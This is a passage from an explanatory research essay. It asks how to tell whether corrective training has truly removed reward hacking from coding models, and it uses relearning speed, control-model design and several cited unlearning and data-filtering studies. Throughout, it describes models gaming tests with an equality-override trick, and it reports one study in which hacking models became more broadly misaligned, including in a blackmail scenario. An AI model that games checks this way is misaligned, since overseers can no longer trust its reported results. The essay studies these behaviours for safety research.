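Comparing the corrected hacker with the never-hacking control isolates the effect of past hacking. Both models have practiced the same coding problems with RL and gone through the same corrective training, but only the corrected hacker has earned reward with the trick. Comparing the honest model with the never-hacking control shows what corrective training does to a model with no hacking to correct. The uncorrected hacker starts above the threshold, so it has no useful relearning time, but it confirms that the first stage taught the trick.

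In an invented example, the corrected hacker needs 20 steps to return to the trick, the never-hacking control needs 60 to learn it, and the base model needs 160. Compared with the base model, the corrected hacker appears to learn the trick 8 times faster. But the other training accounts for a factor of 160/60, or about 2.7, so only a factor of 60/20 = 3 comes from the history of hacking. Savings fall from 87.5% against the base model to about 67% against the never-hacking control, which is still a sizable effect.

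Suppose also that the honest model, which skipped the corrective training, needs 40 steps. Then RL on coding problems made the trick four times faster to learn (160 steps to 40), and the corrective training made it take 50% longer (40 steps to 60). A researcher who used the honest model as the only control would calculate a twofold speed-up and underestimate the effect of the hacking history, because the general slowdown from corrective training would cancel part of it.

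A model with no hacks must also be able to go through the corrective training. This is easy with supervised fine-tuning on honest solutions or more RL on the patched reward. It is harder if the correction penalizes each use of the trick, because the never-hacking control would never trigger the penalty. The researcher could show examples of the trick, marked as bad, to the control, but then the trick would no longer be new to it. The control may already have seen the trick in pretraining, in which case no strictly never-taught model exists. The researcher should also read samples from the models trained on the patched reward, in case they have found a different exploit.

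### What to match

The corrected hacker and the never-hacking control can take the same number of training steps in both stages, but the two models without corrective training take fewer in total. Researchers can match those too by adding an equal amount of unrelated training, though the uncorrected hacker might lose some of its habit. Matching passes through the data does not match steps when the datasets differ in size. Kaleem trained his never-taught models for as many passes as the present anchor, but on 540 examples rather than 972, so they took about 44% fewer steps.

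Starting hack rates can differ even when they all look like zero. If a researcher finds no hacks in 1,000 samples, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. At that rate, an RL step that samples 1,000 programs would contain about three rewarded hacks, while a model with a true rate of one in a million would need 1,000 such steps, on average, to produce one. Measuring rates this low takes too many samples to be practical. A better check is to write out a few solutions that use the trick and compare the probability each model gives them, as Kaleem did with the cities. This would also reveal over-suppression. If the corrected hacker starts with a higher rate, the researcher should not try to train the difference away, since it may be left over from the hacking.

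Skill at the actual task matters because honest solutions also earn a hackable reward. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes models that moved from honest solving back to hacking during RL. When the experimenters capped the number of correct solutions that could count in each update, and lowered the cap in stages from 50 to 10, hacking returned sooner in both models tested. With easier problems, one of the two never returned to hacking. A model that solves most problems honestly has less to gain from cheating, so a stronger coder may return to hacking later regardless of its history.

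This could well bias the main contrast. The hacker got full reward in the first stage without solving the problems, so it probably learned less about solving them than the model trained on the patched reward. If it is still the weaker coder after correction, it may return to the trick sooner for that reason alone, making the speed-up look too large. The researcher can use Kaleem's matched operating point and choose checkpoints that solve equal shares of the problems under the patched tests, though the two models may then have trained for different numbers of steps. If it isn't possible to match both solve rate and training steps, running the comparison once with each matched would show how much the choice matters.

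Common optimizers, such as Adam, keep running averages of past gradients that affect how far and in which direction the weights move. If the corrected hacker resumes with the averages from its corrective training while the control starts with none, their first steps will differ for reasons unrelated to the trick. When relearning takes only 20 steps, that difference could account for a large part of the result. The simplest solution is to reset the optimizer for every model before the final stage and use the same learning-rate schedule.

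Finally, the researcher should repeat every stage with several random seeds, including the first stage and the corrective training. Repeating only the final stage would show how much relearning varies for one control, but not how much controls differ from each other. When Yang and Yeung rebuilt their never-taught models from independent runs, the loss on individual facts shifted. The 90th percentile of these shifts ranged from 0.82 to 2.92 nats across five model families, with a median of 0.93. RL may well vary more, because the results depend heavily on when a model first happens to find the trick. If three never-hacking controls in the invented example took 35, 60 and 90 steps, the speed-up from hacking history would range from 1.75 to 4.5 times, even with the corrected hacker fixed at 20 steps.

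## What removal can mean when pretraining already contained the behavior

None of the control models described so far has earned reward with the equality trick, but all of them were probably trained on text about something like it. Pretraining data contain news stories about cars that ran cleanly only during emissions tests, complaints about programmers who hard-code expected answers, and research papers on reward hacking. Python's standard library includes an object called ANY that compares equal to everything, which has legitimate uses in testing. A model that learned Python from the web therefore has most of the knowledge it needs for the trick before RL begins.

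This makes it hard to say what corrective training would have to remove, since the pretraining data of any useful coding model probably includes test tampering in some form.

Some models also cheat occasionally before they are trained to. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports how often language models cheated on HumanEval, a standard set of Python problems, before and after training on a different task where cheating was possible. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct started at 3% and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B at 4%. After supervised fine-tuning and RL, they reached 38% and 41%. The starting rates may not come from pretraining alone, since Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had already been trained to follow instructions after pretraining. But both models already cheated sometimes, so RL had existing behavior to reinforce.

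### Capability and disposition

A model that hacks 3% of the time has both the capability to write a hack and some disposition to do so unasked. A researcher can test the capability by asking for code that passes the tests without solving the problem, and the disposition by counting hacks when the prompt asks only for a solution.

Corrective training for reward hacking usually targets the model's disposition to hack. A company would hardly want to remove the capability, since a model that can't define a custom equality check, or recognize a bad one in someone else's code, is a worse programmer. If "removed" meant that the model could no longer write such a hack, almost no corrected model would qualify.

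Relearning speed depends both on whether the model can produce the trick at all and on how disposed it is to use it, because a stronger disposition gives RL its first rewarded examples sooner. But *SimHack* (2026), a study of how to predict when hacking will begin in a planned RL run, found that a higher initial hack rate did not necessarily mean an earlier onset. With the same starting model, changing the order of the training problems, the number of samples per problem or the learning rate could markedly change how hacking developed. So counting hacks beforehand can't replace the relearning test, and a relearning time describes a model only under a particular training recipe.

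### A definition that works for facts

Deeb and Roger's definition of removal, mentioned earlier in connection with over-suppression, avoids the need for a never-taught model. Their example is the question of whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. The right answer is 1948. Imagine a second world in which it is 1949 and the training data agree. Train a model in each world and apply the same unlearning method to both. Deeb and Roger count the fact as removed if the final weights give no clue about which world a model came from. The weights can still differ, because training is partly random, but the difference must not depend on the answer. In symbols,

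I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where Y is the answer, θ stands for the weights after the original training, U is the unlearning process, and I is again mutual information.

If the two worlds are equally likely, the answer is worth one bit. Suppose that someone who inspects the weights after unlearning can still name the right world 90% of the time. Then the weights retain at least

1 + 0.9·log₂(0.9) + 0.1·log₂(0.1) ≈ 0.53 bits

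about the answer, so the unlearning has removed at most about half of it.

Under the definition, both of these models can retain everything else they learned about the WHO. That includes enough general information to rule out a founding date a million years ago, which no unlearning method should have to erase. Deeb and Roger therefore limit the definition to questions whose answers are practically impossible to guess.

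### Does it carry over to a strategy?

To apply the definition to the equality trick, we have to decide what Y is. One candidate is whether the trick works. But it works because Python lets programmers decide what equality means for their own objects. A world in which it failed would need a different Python, with different manuals and different code throughout the training data. And a model that keeps its general knowledge of Python can work the trick out again, so this Y fails the condition that nobody could guess it. (Deeb and Roger acknowledge a similar limit on their own retraining test, which does not cover skills such as coding because a skill is hard to split into independent facts.)

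Models seem to find exploits by exploration. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), five models played series of text games that contained an exploit, with a memory of the earlier games in each series. Two of the models never hacked. The other three, GPT-5-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, often played several games, winning some and losing some, before they first used the exploit. After that they almost always used it again. Their weights stayed fixed throughout, so they found the exploit with abilities they already had and kept using it because it was in their memory. The experiment can't show that they came up with hacking on their own, since their developers may well have trained them on tasks that rewarded it. Still, erasing one exploit from a model's weights would not stop the model from finding it again by exploration.

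A better candidate for Y is the model's training history. For each copy of the base model, we toss a coin, H, and train the copy with RL on the hackable reward if it lands heads or the patched reward if it lands tails. We then put every copy through the same corrective training and test whether I(U(θ); H) = 0. General knowledge about Python doesn't help predict a coin toss, so H is as arbitrary as a founding date. With this choice of Y, the definition applies to reward hacking.

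It also makes clear what the relearning test can establish. A relearning time, like a model's outputs, can't reveal more about H than the weights do:

I(relearning time; H) ≤ I(U(θ); H).

If the two groups relearn at reliably different speeds, correction left some information about their history intact. Equal speeds don't rule this out, because information may remain in a form that doesn't affect relearning.

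Requiring zero mutual information with H is too strict in one way and, for some purposes, too lenient in another. The copies that hacked got less practice at honest solutions, and their weights could show this even if every trace of the trick were gone. But if the copies that hacked and the copies that didn't could all start using the trick within five steps, their history would make no difference and the standard could be met, though few people would describe the trick as removed.

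A third option is to ask whether corrective training removed some arbitrary detail of the trick. Suppose two exploits were equally easy to find and chance decided which one the model learned. Which exploit it learned would then be an arbitrary fact, much like the WHO's founding date, and corrective training might remove that fact while leaving the general strategy.

### Reading about hacking

Past hacking is not the only thing that can make a model quick to hack. Hu, Wright and colleagues, in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, a 2025 post from Anthropic, tested whether reading about it is enough. They had a language model write two sets of documents. One described a world in which Anthropic's model Claude always reward hacks when given the chance, and the other a world in which Claude never does. Both sets discussed reward hacking without demonstrating it.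 Hu and colleagues then continued the training of several pretrained models on one set or the other, using 150 million tokens of the first and 92 million of the second. (A token is a word or piece of a word.)

They tested the models on tasks that tempted them to cut corners, such as writing a glowing product review from a list of specifications. These are the rates of reward hacking for the two most capable models:

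| Model | No added documents | Pro-hacking documents | Anti-hacking documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| XL | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Haiku | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |

Pro-hacking documents alone roughly doubled the hack rate, and anti-hacking documents alone reduced it by about a quarter. The effect was less consistent in some other models. The pro-hacking documents did not increase hacking in one, and the anti-hacking documents did not reduce it in the smallest, which struggled to give coherent answers. The measure is also rather loose. A language model judged the answers, and some of its criteria, such as whether a text used "overly complex or pretentious language", would count a good deal of ordinary bad writing as hacking.

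A second test was closer to the equality trick. The models were given the code that would grade their programs, which had a flaw that let them overwrite the test. After a short round of RL that rewarded only correct formatting, the Haiku model trained on the pro-hacking documents tried to overwrite the test in 0.09% of cases, compared with 0.02% without added documents and 0.01% with the anti-hacking ones. More realistic post-training brought the rate to zero, or close enough that the difference could be noise.

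Hu and colleagues also ran something like a relearning test. They took models that, after supervised training, reasoned very little about how to get reward, and trained them with RL in a setting that accepted both honest and hacking solutions. Hacking rose in every model, but those trained on the pro-hacking documents reasoned about reward substantially more often than the others. So the documents had left an effect that was barely visible in the models' behavior before RL. This effect was in the models' reasoning, though, and Hu and colleagues don't report that hacking itself came back faster. They present all these results as preliminary.

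Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found that training a model on documents about reward hacking made it start hacking sooner during RL. They generated about 56,000 documents (some 200 million tokens) that presented reward hacking as a helpful way for developers to find flaws in their tests. They trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on these, mixed with an equal number of ordinary documents, and then gave this model and the original Llama the same RL on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests. A program could pass by quitting before the tests ran or by recognizing the test inputs and returning the expected outputs.

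Nearly every run of the model trained on the documents was hacking after 10 to 15 steps, while the original Llama learned to hack more slowly and less reliably. Neither model had been through this RL before, so the head start came from the documents. A comparison with the original Llama would therefore show positive savings for a behavior that the other model had never practiced in the experiment. Jose and Stastny attribute the head start to both the information about the hacks in the documents and the documents' approving tone. The tone probably mattered a good deal, because the prompt already explained both hacks to every model.

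Jose and Stastny had written the documents for another purpose. Models that learn to reward hack sometimes start to misbehave much more widely, for instance by helping malicious users, and they hoped that a model which regarded hacking as acceptable would not do this. In conversation, the training seemed to have worked. The model spoke well of reward hacking, held to this view when challenged, and rated its own hacks more favorably than the original Llama did. But after RL it was more misaligned, scoring between 0.37 and 0.55 across runs on a combined measure of misbehavior, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the original Llama.

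Part of this gap existed before RL, mostly because of a single scenario that tempts the model to commit blackmail. Without that scenario, learning to hack raised the document-trained model's score from 0.298 to 0.432, but the original Llama's only from 0.265 to 0.298. Jose and Stastny suggest that pretraining had already linked reward hacking with bad conduct, and that the documents changed what the model said about hacking without breaking the link. They tested only one model and one set of problems, and a larger or better collection of documents might do more. Still, their result is a reason not to be reassured when a corrected model condemns reward hacking whenever asked, because those answers tell us little about what further training would bring out.

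### Taking the behavior out of the pretraining data

If training on text about hacking has these effects, the cleanest reference would seem to be a model trained without any. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) took this approach with dangerous biology in *Deep Ignorance*, training language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their stronger filter removed every pretraining document that contained at least two terms from a list of biological keywords, about 8% of the total. The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated subjects and much worse on questions about dangerous biology.

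O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the models the missing biology by fine-tuning them for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as long as earlier models with safeguards added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal activations on dangerous material, but it taught the filtered models no dangerous biology. Unrelated training can restore knowledge that was only suppressed, but a model that never had the knowledge needs some source for it.

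O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering pretraining data works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of the documents, but not for propensities such as toxicity or compliance with harmful requests, which don't require precise knowledge. They examined models that other researchers had pretrained on data with toxic text filtered out, and found that these were not consistently harder to retrain than models pretrained on unfiltered data.

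Reward hacking involves both knowledge and propensity. The equality trick is knowledge, but filtering it out would also remove much of what is written about equality and testing in Python, leaving the model a poor programmer. The general tendency to aim at the test instead of the task is a propensity, and may not depend on any particular set of documents. Even after filtering, the biology models could use dangerous information when it appeared in their prompt. Similarly, a coding model that can see its own grading script has much of the information it needs to hack the reward.

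For dispositions, it isn't even clear that a filtered model is the right baseline for complete removal. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) filtered out discussion of AI systems instead of biology, and compared the result with models trained on extra stories about AI. They asked each model, in the role of an AI assistant, to choose between an acceptable and an unacceptable action in thousands of scenarios involving, for example, deception or avoiding shutdown. The unfiltered model chose the unacceptable action 45% of the time and the filtered model 31%. Adding documents about badly behaved AI raised the unfiltered model's rate to 51%, while adding documents about well-behaved AI lowered it to 9%.

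In experiments by Tice and colleagues, a model trained on almost no text about AI misconduct still chose misconduct in nearly a third of cases, while a model trained on a lot of text about AI, both good and bad, chose it far less often. After identical post-training, the model trained on extra stories of bad behavior was less misaligned than the unfiltered one, perhaps because earlier exposure made the behavior easier to train away. The researchers trained one model per condition and used two-option questions, where blind guessing would score 50%, and none of the questions required the model to hack anything. But the results count against the idea that less exposure to a behavior always makes a model less disposed toward it, and therefore against treating a filtered model as the natural standard for removal.

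### Three reference points

A researcher could compare the corrected coding model with a model pretrained on filtered data, with its own base model before RL, or with a model that had the same RL on a patched reward. In an invented example, the corrected model returns to the equality trick after 60 steps, and the other models take the times shown here.

| Reference model | Steps to learn the trick | Savings of the corrected model | What "removed" would mean |
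|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained on filtered data | 400 | 85% | Nothing remains from any source, including pretraining |
| Base model before RL | 160 | 62.5% | Nothing remains from RL or anything after it |
| Same RL on a patched reward | 60 | 0% | Nothing remains from having earned reward with the trick |

The corrected model passes the last of these tests and fails the other two, although its weights are the same in each.

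Of the three models, only the filtered one could reveal a capability from pretraining. It also takes by far the most computing to produce. Each of Tice and colleagues' pretraining runs took about 20,000 hours on a high-end chip and produced a model well behind the best ones. Nobody could be sure that the filter had caught everything.

With the base model as the reference, "removed" means that the capability and disposition are back where they were before RL, which may already include hacking in a few percent of attempts. If honest coding practice makes the trick easier to learn, comparing against the base model also penalizes the corrected model for that practice. This is why the controls described earlier include RL on a patched reward.

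That third reference comes closest to what corrective training is supposed to undo, but it isn't neutral either. If the base model tries the trick in 3% of its samples, those attempts fail under the patched reward, and RL makes them rarer. The patched model has then learned that the trick fails, so it may take longer to learn the trick than a model that practiced coding without ever trying it. This would make the corrected model's savings look larger. Checking how often the patched model attempted the trick during RL would give some idea of how much this matters.

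### Is removal undefined here?

One response to these difficulties is to drop the idea of removal for reward hacking and compare only how readily the behavior returns. No available model lacks the behavior completely, a capable model can work out the strategy again, and the disposition has no obvious zero level. If a model relearns the trick in 30 steps after one corrective method and in 90 after another, the second method made the trick harder to revive. On this view, there is no further question about whether either method removed it.

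On the alternative view, removal is well defined once someone names the reference. Similarly, a hill's height depends on whether we measure from sea level or from the valley floor, but it is well defined once we choose. The question in each row of the table has an answer, and the coin toss H lets us state the last question in a precise mathematical form.

The second view seems better for behavior that RL added, because a developer can repeat the RL without the flaw and see what difference the flaw made. It is much less convincing for the general disposition to hack, because any choice of pretraining data would be partly arbitrary. The first view is right that "removed" means very little without a stated reference.

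To find out whether its correction undid the damage from the flawed tests, the company should compare the corrected model with the one that was trained on the patched reward and never hacked. In the invented example the result is encouraging, because both models need only 60 steps to learn the trick. But the company doesn't need a reference to decide whether to run another 1,000 steps of RL on tests that may have the same flaw. If the flaw is there, either model would have plenty of time to learn the trick.

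## Why a suppressed behavior returns quickly

To use the equality trick, a coding model has to detect that tests will check its program, be able to redefine equality in Python, and tend to write that code when someone asks for an honest solution. Corrective training can stop the trick by changing only that tendency. The model then has to relearn only the tendency, while a model that starts with none of the three has to learn them all.

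A hypothetical network with two weights shows how large the effect can be. Its output is the product of the weights, a·b, and the behavior is fully present when the output is 1. The weight b represents the strength of an internal feature, and a represents the strength of the connection from that feature to the output. If corrective training cuts the connection but leaves the feature intact, then a = 0 and b = 1. In a network that never learned the behavior, both weights might be 0.01. The first network outputs 0 and the second outputs 0.0001, so nobody could tell them apart by their behavior.

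Now train both toward an output of 1 by gradient descent on the error ½(1 − ab)². Each step changes the weights by

Δa = η·b·(1 − ab)

Δb = η·a·(1 − ab)

where η is the learning rate. How far each weight moves depends on the size of the other. With η = 0.01, the first step raises the suppressed network's output from 0 to 0.01. In the never-taught network, each weight moves by only about 0.0001, and the output barely changes. The suppressed network reaches an output of 0.5 after about 60 steps and the never-taught one after about 460, so the savings are 87%.

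The example assumes that corrective training leaves the feature intact. An experiment is needed to find out whether training a real network also leaves it intact, and for how long.

### Fast suppression and slow decay

Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, trained small transformers on strings from an artificial grammar. (This is a different Lee from the one behind the English and Korean experiment.) Each string starts from one hidden symbol, which expands into a pair of symbols. Each of those expands into another pair, and after four levels there are 16 visible tokens. In the main experiment, each symbol could expand into any of six interchangeable pairs.

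After a million steps of pretraining, Luo and colleagues deleted three of the six expansion rules for every symbol at every level, then fine-tuned the model on strings that used only the other three. The fine-tuning did not penalize the deleted rules, which only stopped appearing in the data. This procedure resembles correcting a reward hacker by fine-tuning it on honest solutions.

Because the researchers had built the grammar, they could test separately whether the model still wrote with the deleted rules and whether it could still read them. For writing, they sampled strings from the model and counted how often it used the deleted rules. For reading, they took a string, replaced one symbol's expansion with a deleted expansion of the same symbol, and compared the model's activations on the two versions. A model that still treats the two expansions as equivalent should have nearly the same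 activations for both.

At first, the model mostly lost the tendency to use the deleted rules but kept its knowledge of them. The share of deleted rules in the strings it generated soon fell from about half to near zero, but its activations hardly changed until it had trained for orders of magnitude more steps. In the meantime, given a string full of deleted rules, it still predicted the next token about as well as possible. When a string started with deleted rules, the model did not continue using them, except in a few cases at the top level of the grammar, where the two halves of the string join.

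The two changes depend differently on the learning rate. Luo and colleagues used the optimizer Adam, which rescales its updates so that each weight moves by roughly η per step, however large or small the gradient is. If successive updates push a weight the same way, it has moved about ηt after t steps. If they push in random directions, they largely cancel out, and the weight has moved only about η√t. The number of steps needed to move a distance d is therefore

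t ≈ d/η for a steady push

t ≈ (d/η)² for random pushes.

When the model was fine-tuned at three learning rates (η) spanning a factor of ten, the time until it stopped writing with the deleted rules (suppression) scaled with 1/η, while the time until its activations changed (decay) scaled with 1/η². At a tenth of the learning rate, suppression therefore takes ten times as long, but decay takes a hundred times as long.

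This fits the explanation that training on the new data steadily pushes the model to stop writing with the deleted rules, since predicting them is now always a mistake. But it doesn't push the model to lose or keep the ability to read them. That ability gradually declines because random differences between training batches shift the weights.

Luo and colleagues tested this by changing the loss to ignore any wrong token whose score was already 8 nats below the highest. The model then stopped suppressing the deleted rules any further, but its activations changed on the same schedule as before. In another test, they pulled the weights back toward their pretrained values during fine-tuning. A strong enough pull preserved the ability to read the deleted rules for the whole run, but the model stopped writing with them just as quickly. Strong enough weight decay, which shrinks weights toward zero,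 made the ability to read them disappear sooner.

Developers often fine-tune with a low learning rate, or keep the weights close to the original model's, to protect a model's other skills. These results suggest that such precautions also protect whatever produced the unwanted behavior. However, Luo and colleagues studied only supervised fine-tuning, and mainly fine-tuning that narrows the data without adding anything new.

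### Relearning at different stages of forgetting

To see how this affects relearning, Luo and colleagues took copies of the model from many points in the fine-tuning and trained them on the full grammar again. They counted the steps until deleted rules made up 45% of the rules the model used at a given level, close to their 50% share in the full grammar. For comparison, they trained a randomly initialized network the same way.

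When Luo and colleagues began retraining the model after it had stopped using the deleted rules in its output but before its activations had changed, it relearned the rules at the upper three levels of the grammar much faster than a randomly initialized network learned them. The advantage was greatest at the top, which makes sense because higher rules take much longer to learn from scratch. Under their scaling law for pretraining, the fourth level needs 36 times as much data as the second when each symbol has six expansions, but suppressing the fourth level took only about three times as long as suppressing the second. They think the difference arises because fine-tuning reuses features that pretraining had to build, though they can derive the suppression times only for the lowest level.

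The advantage shrank as fine-tuning went on. By the last copy, the model could no longer read the deleted rules, and it relearned the top level faster than the random network did but the other three levels more slowly.

The lowest level was an exception. Its rules specify only which pairs of tokens may appear side by side, and a random network learns them within very few steps. The fine-tuned model has to undo its suppression first, because it has learned that the deleted pairs never occur. It therefore relearned the rules more slowly than the random network at every stage, even while a linear probe could still read the relevant symbols almost perfectly. Savings alone would have suggested that training had removed these rules while they were still intact. Something similar may have happened in *UNO*, where image generators that had unlearned a handwritten digit produced less of it after retraining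 than a model that had never been taught it.

Suppression slowed relearning at the other levels too. Relearning times began to rise while the probe's score was still near its maximum, so loss of the representations can't have been the only cause. Over the same period, the model gave the deleted rules lower and lower probabilities, which retraining had to raise again.

This relearning test used a single random seed and a weak comparison model, a random network. That network has to learn the whole grammar, including the half that the fine-tuned model kept practicing. A model trained only on the kept rules would be a better comparison, and it might also have learned the deleted rules quickly.

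In a second experiment, Luo and colleagues trained a transformer with about 34 million parameters on documents whose sentences switched at random between English and French, then fine-tuned it on English only. The model had almost stopped writing French long before step 100, but its internal representations of French began to deteriorate only after that. They then retrained copies from different steps on the bilingual text. The copy from step 100 recovered its French almost immediately. Copies from step 1,000 and later took far longer, nearly as long as a model trained only on English.

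So a thousand steps of ordinary English training removed most of the savings, although the training wasn't aimed at erasing French. The English-only model also learned French faster than a randomly initialized one. If the random network had been the only baseline, even the late copies would have appeared to have large savings, and we would have mistaken the help they got from English for a memory of French.

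The two times were much closer here than in the artificial grammar. Luo and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on Python code that used only one style of indentation or string formatting, and found a similar separation "in limited cases". How long suppressed habits survive in large coding models is therefore rather uncertain.

### Matching a never-taught model's outputs

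Lee and colleagues trained a bilingual English and Korean model to match the outputs of an English-only model. The bilingual model still relearned Korean much faster than the English-only model learned it. This is good evidence against the idea that a suppressed behavior returns quickly only because crude corrective training leaves the model's outputs slightly different from those of a model that never had the behavior.

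The matching covered Korean text as well as English. At each position in a text, the student model adjusted its probabilities for the next token to bring them closer to the teacher's, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL = Σ p_teacher(token) · log[ p_teacher(token) / p_student(token) ]

This sum over all possible tokens is zero only when the two models give every token the same probability. In the experiment it fell close to zero, so the bilingual student predicted Korean about as badly as a model that had never learned it. Since the models started with nearly the same outputs, neither a higher starting level nor over-suppression can explain the difference in relearning speed.

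The randomly initialized student in the same experiment had no such head start. Many weight settings give the same outputs, and training tends to reach one near its starting point. The bilingual student started with features for Korean, and matching only had to stop them from affecting its predictions. The random student started without these features, and matching gave it little pressure to develop them. Its training data included Korean text, but the predictions it copied came from a teacher with hardly any ability in Korean.

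This is hard to reconcile with the result for French. Luo and colleagues' model lost nearly all its savings within a thousand steps of English, whereas the bilingual student kept much of its advantage through a full pass over its pretraining data, at a higher peak learning rate. One possible reason is that the matching data still contained Korean, and having to respond to it in a particular way may have kept some of the student's Korean features in use. Luo and colleagues' model saw no French during fine-tuning. Neither experiment tested this explanation, but it would be easy to check by repeating the matching on English text only.

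A developer who wants to remove a capability usually doesn't have a model that was never taught it, so Lee and colleagues tried teachers made by ordinary unlearning. They used gradient difference, RMU and MaxEnt, which pushes a model's predictions on the forgotten material toward a uniform guess. They then trained a randomly initialized student to match each teacher. The students relearned the forgotten skill much more slowly than their teachers did, and in some cases about as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. Because a student copies its teacher's outputs, including any over-suppression, the difference in relearning speed has to come mostly from the networks' internals.

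However, a student trained to copy a worse teacher also turns out worse. After RMU, the arithmetic teacher solved only 62% of addition and subtraction problems, and it still solved 6.8% of the multiplication and division problems it was meant to unlearn. After MaxEnt, it solved 80% and 1.3%. Copying the RMU teacher also gave less protection against relearning.

Training a new network from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues developed a method that starts partway between the old network and a random one. They call it UNDO, for Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs. (Distillation is the usual name for training one model to match another's outputs.) First, they suppress the capability with ordinary unlearning. Next, they damage a copy of the suppressed model by shrinking all its weights and adding noise:

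θ_perturbed = (1 − α)·θ_suppressed + α·β·N

θ_suppressed stands for the weights after unlearning, and N for random values of the kind used to initialize a network. The mixing coefficient α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old network to discard, and β sets the size of the noise. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, every weight shrinks to 40% of its value and receives a little noise. With both at 1, nothing remains of the old network. Finally, they repair the damaged copy by training it to match the undamaged suppressed model, until it recovers at least 95% of that model's performance on the knowledge it should retain or has gone through the pretraining data once.

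Increasing α made relearning slower and the repair longer. For Korean, the trade-off was roughly linear, and even α = 0.2 helped noticeably. For multiplication and division, the improvement became meaningful only at about 0.55. The size of the noise mattered much less than α, and shrinking the weights without adding noise could also work. At its strongest setting, UNDO made a model as resistant to relearning as one retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, using 60 to 80% of the compute. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires checking all of it.

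UNDO did less well on a larger model, Google's Gemma-2-2B, when Lee and colleagues used it to remove knowledge relevant to biological weapons and cyberattacks. They could repair the model on only 300 million tokens, about 0.015% of what Google had used to train it. With α = 0.25, the model's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell by about 5 percentage points, and UNDO had no clear advantage over other methods designed to resist relearning. With α = 0.6, the score fell from 55% to 25%, which is what guessing would give on the test's four-option questions. Lee and colleagues expect AI companies to get better results because they have more computing power and the original training data, but the paper does not show this.

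### A forgotten first language

If surviving features cause fast relearning, removing them should slow it down. Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on speech recognition models in *Lost but not erased*. They were interested in people adopted from abroad as young children, who can lose their first language completely and still relearn some of its sounds faster than other people learn them. Researchers usually attribute this to a biological window in early childhood. Neural networks have no such window, so they can show whether ordinary learning is enough to produce the effect.

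Researchers trained models on recordings of one language, such as German, for up to 8,400 updates and then switched to another, such as French. To test how much German remained in the encoder, the part of the model that processes sound, they connected it to a German decoder saved before the switch. After 4,000 updates on French, the decoder predicted the next piece of a German transcript with 25.9% accuracy. Its accuracy was 25.4% when randomly shuffled inputs replaced the encoder's representation of the speech, so by this measure the encoder had lost almost all its German.

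After the French training, they retrained the models on German. Models that had started with German reached 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than models trained only on French, and in 12.8% fewer steps than models that had started with English before switching to French. The second comparison matters more because both groups had already switched languages once. Together, the two results imply that starting with English saved only about 2% of the steps, so most of the advantage came from the earlier training on German specifically.

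The savings are small compared with the 87% in the reward hacking experiment. This may be because a model fluent in French already has much of what it needs to learn German, so early experience adds less.

Most of the remaining knowledge of German was in the first four of the encoder's twelve layers, which process sound before the model can identify speech sounds clearly. A linear probe on these layers identified German speech sounds more accurately than a probe on a French-only model. On the last four layers, it was no more accurate.

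To find out which layers mattered for relearning, Plantinga and colleagues swapped groups of layers between models that had started with German and models that had only heard French. Layers from different networks don't fit together immediately, so they first trained the connections at the edges of each swapped group on French for 2,000 steps. Then they retrained both hybrids on German. Swapping the earliest layers reduced the German-first models' advantage more than swapping the middle or late ones. It is less clear how much of the advantage remained, because they write in the abstract that it "disappeared" but in the introduction that the swap removed "a significant fraction" of it.

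This experiment shows that part of the network affects how fast the model relearns, which finding a trace with a probe would not show. It also shows that the trace need not be much like a memory of the language, since the early layers contain no German words or grammar, only ways of processing sound that happen to suit German.

The trace also lasted. The early layers stopped becoming more like those of a French-only model after about 15,000 updates, even though Plantinga and colleagues never lowered the learning rate after its initial rise. In Luo and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the suppressed knowledge eventually decayed. Plantinga and colleagues suggest that early layers resist change because everything above them depends on them. This is compatible with random drift if French training keeps using the same features, because training would correct any drift that damaged them and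 so increased the error on French. It would not correct drift in a feature used only for German.

For reward hacking, this would mean that the parts of the trick that are also useful for honest programming are the most likely to survive. A model needs to understand custom equality methods and read tests carefully to do its job, so further honest training would maintain both abilities.

### What relearning speed measures

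All these results fit the idea that relearning is faster when the weights are closer to a setting that produces the behavior, but distance alone doesn't determine the speed. In the network with two weights, the suppressed version is about 0.8 from the nearest setting that gives an output of 1, and the never-taught version is about 1.4 away. The never-taught version is less than twice as far away but takes nearly eight times as long to get there, because its first steps are so small.

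How far unlearning moves the weights is a poor predictor of relearning in real models too. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) tested an earlier proposal that unlearning resists relearning better the further it moves the weights from the original model. They used several methods to unlearn facts about fictional authors from two Llama models, then retrained the models on a mixture of forgotten and remembered facts. The rank correlation between the distance moved and the amount of knowledge that came back was only −0.36, where −1 would mean that models that moved further always recovered less. The correlation was −0.10 when they excluded the models made with their own unlearning method. On the smaller Llama model, NPO and RMU moved the weights almost equally far (0.75 and 0.77), but about three times as much knowledge came back after RMU.

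Chen and colleagues argue that it matters more which weights move. Their own measure compares each weight's change with its importance for the forgotten and the remembered material, and it reached a correlation of −0.78. They acknowledge that it is better at telling targeted edits from diffuse ones than at ranking diffuse ones. It rates RMU slightly above NPO, so it doesn't explain the difference between them.

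Their argument for it is the same as the one behind the two-weight example. In a simple layer, the gradient for each weight contains the strength of the input that passes through it:

change in weight ∝ input × error signal

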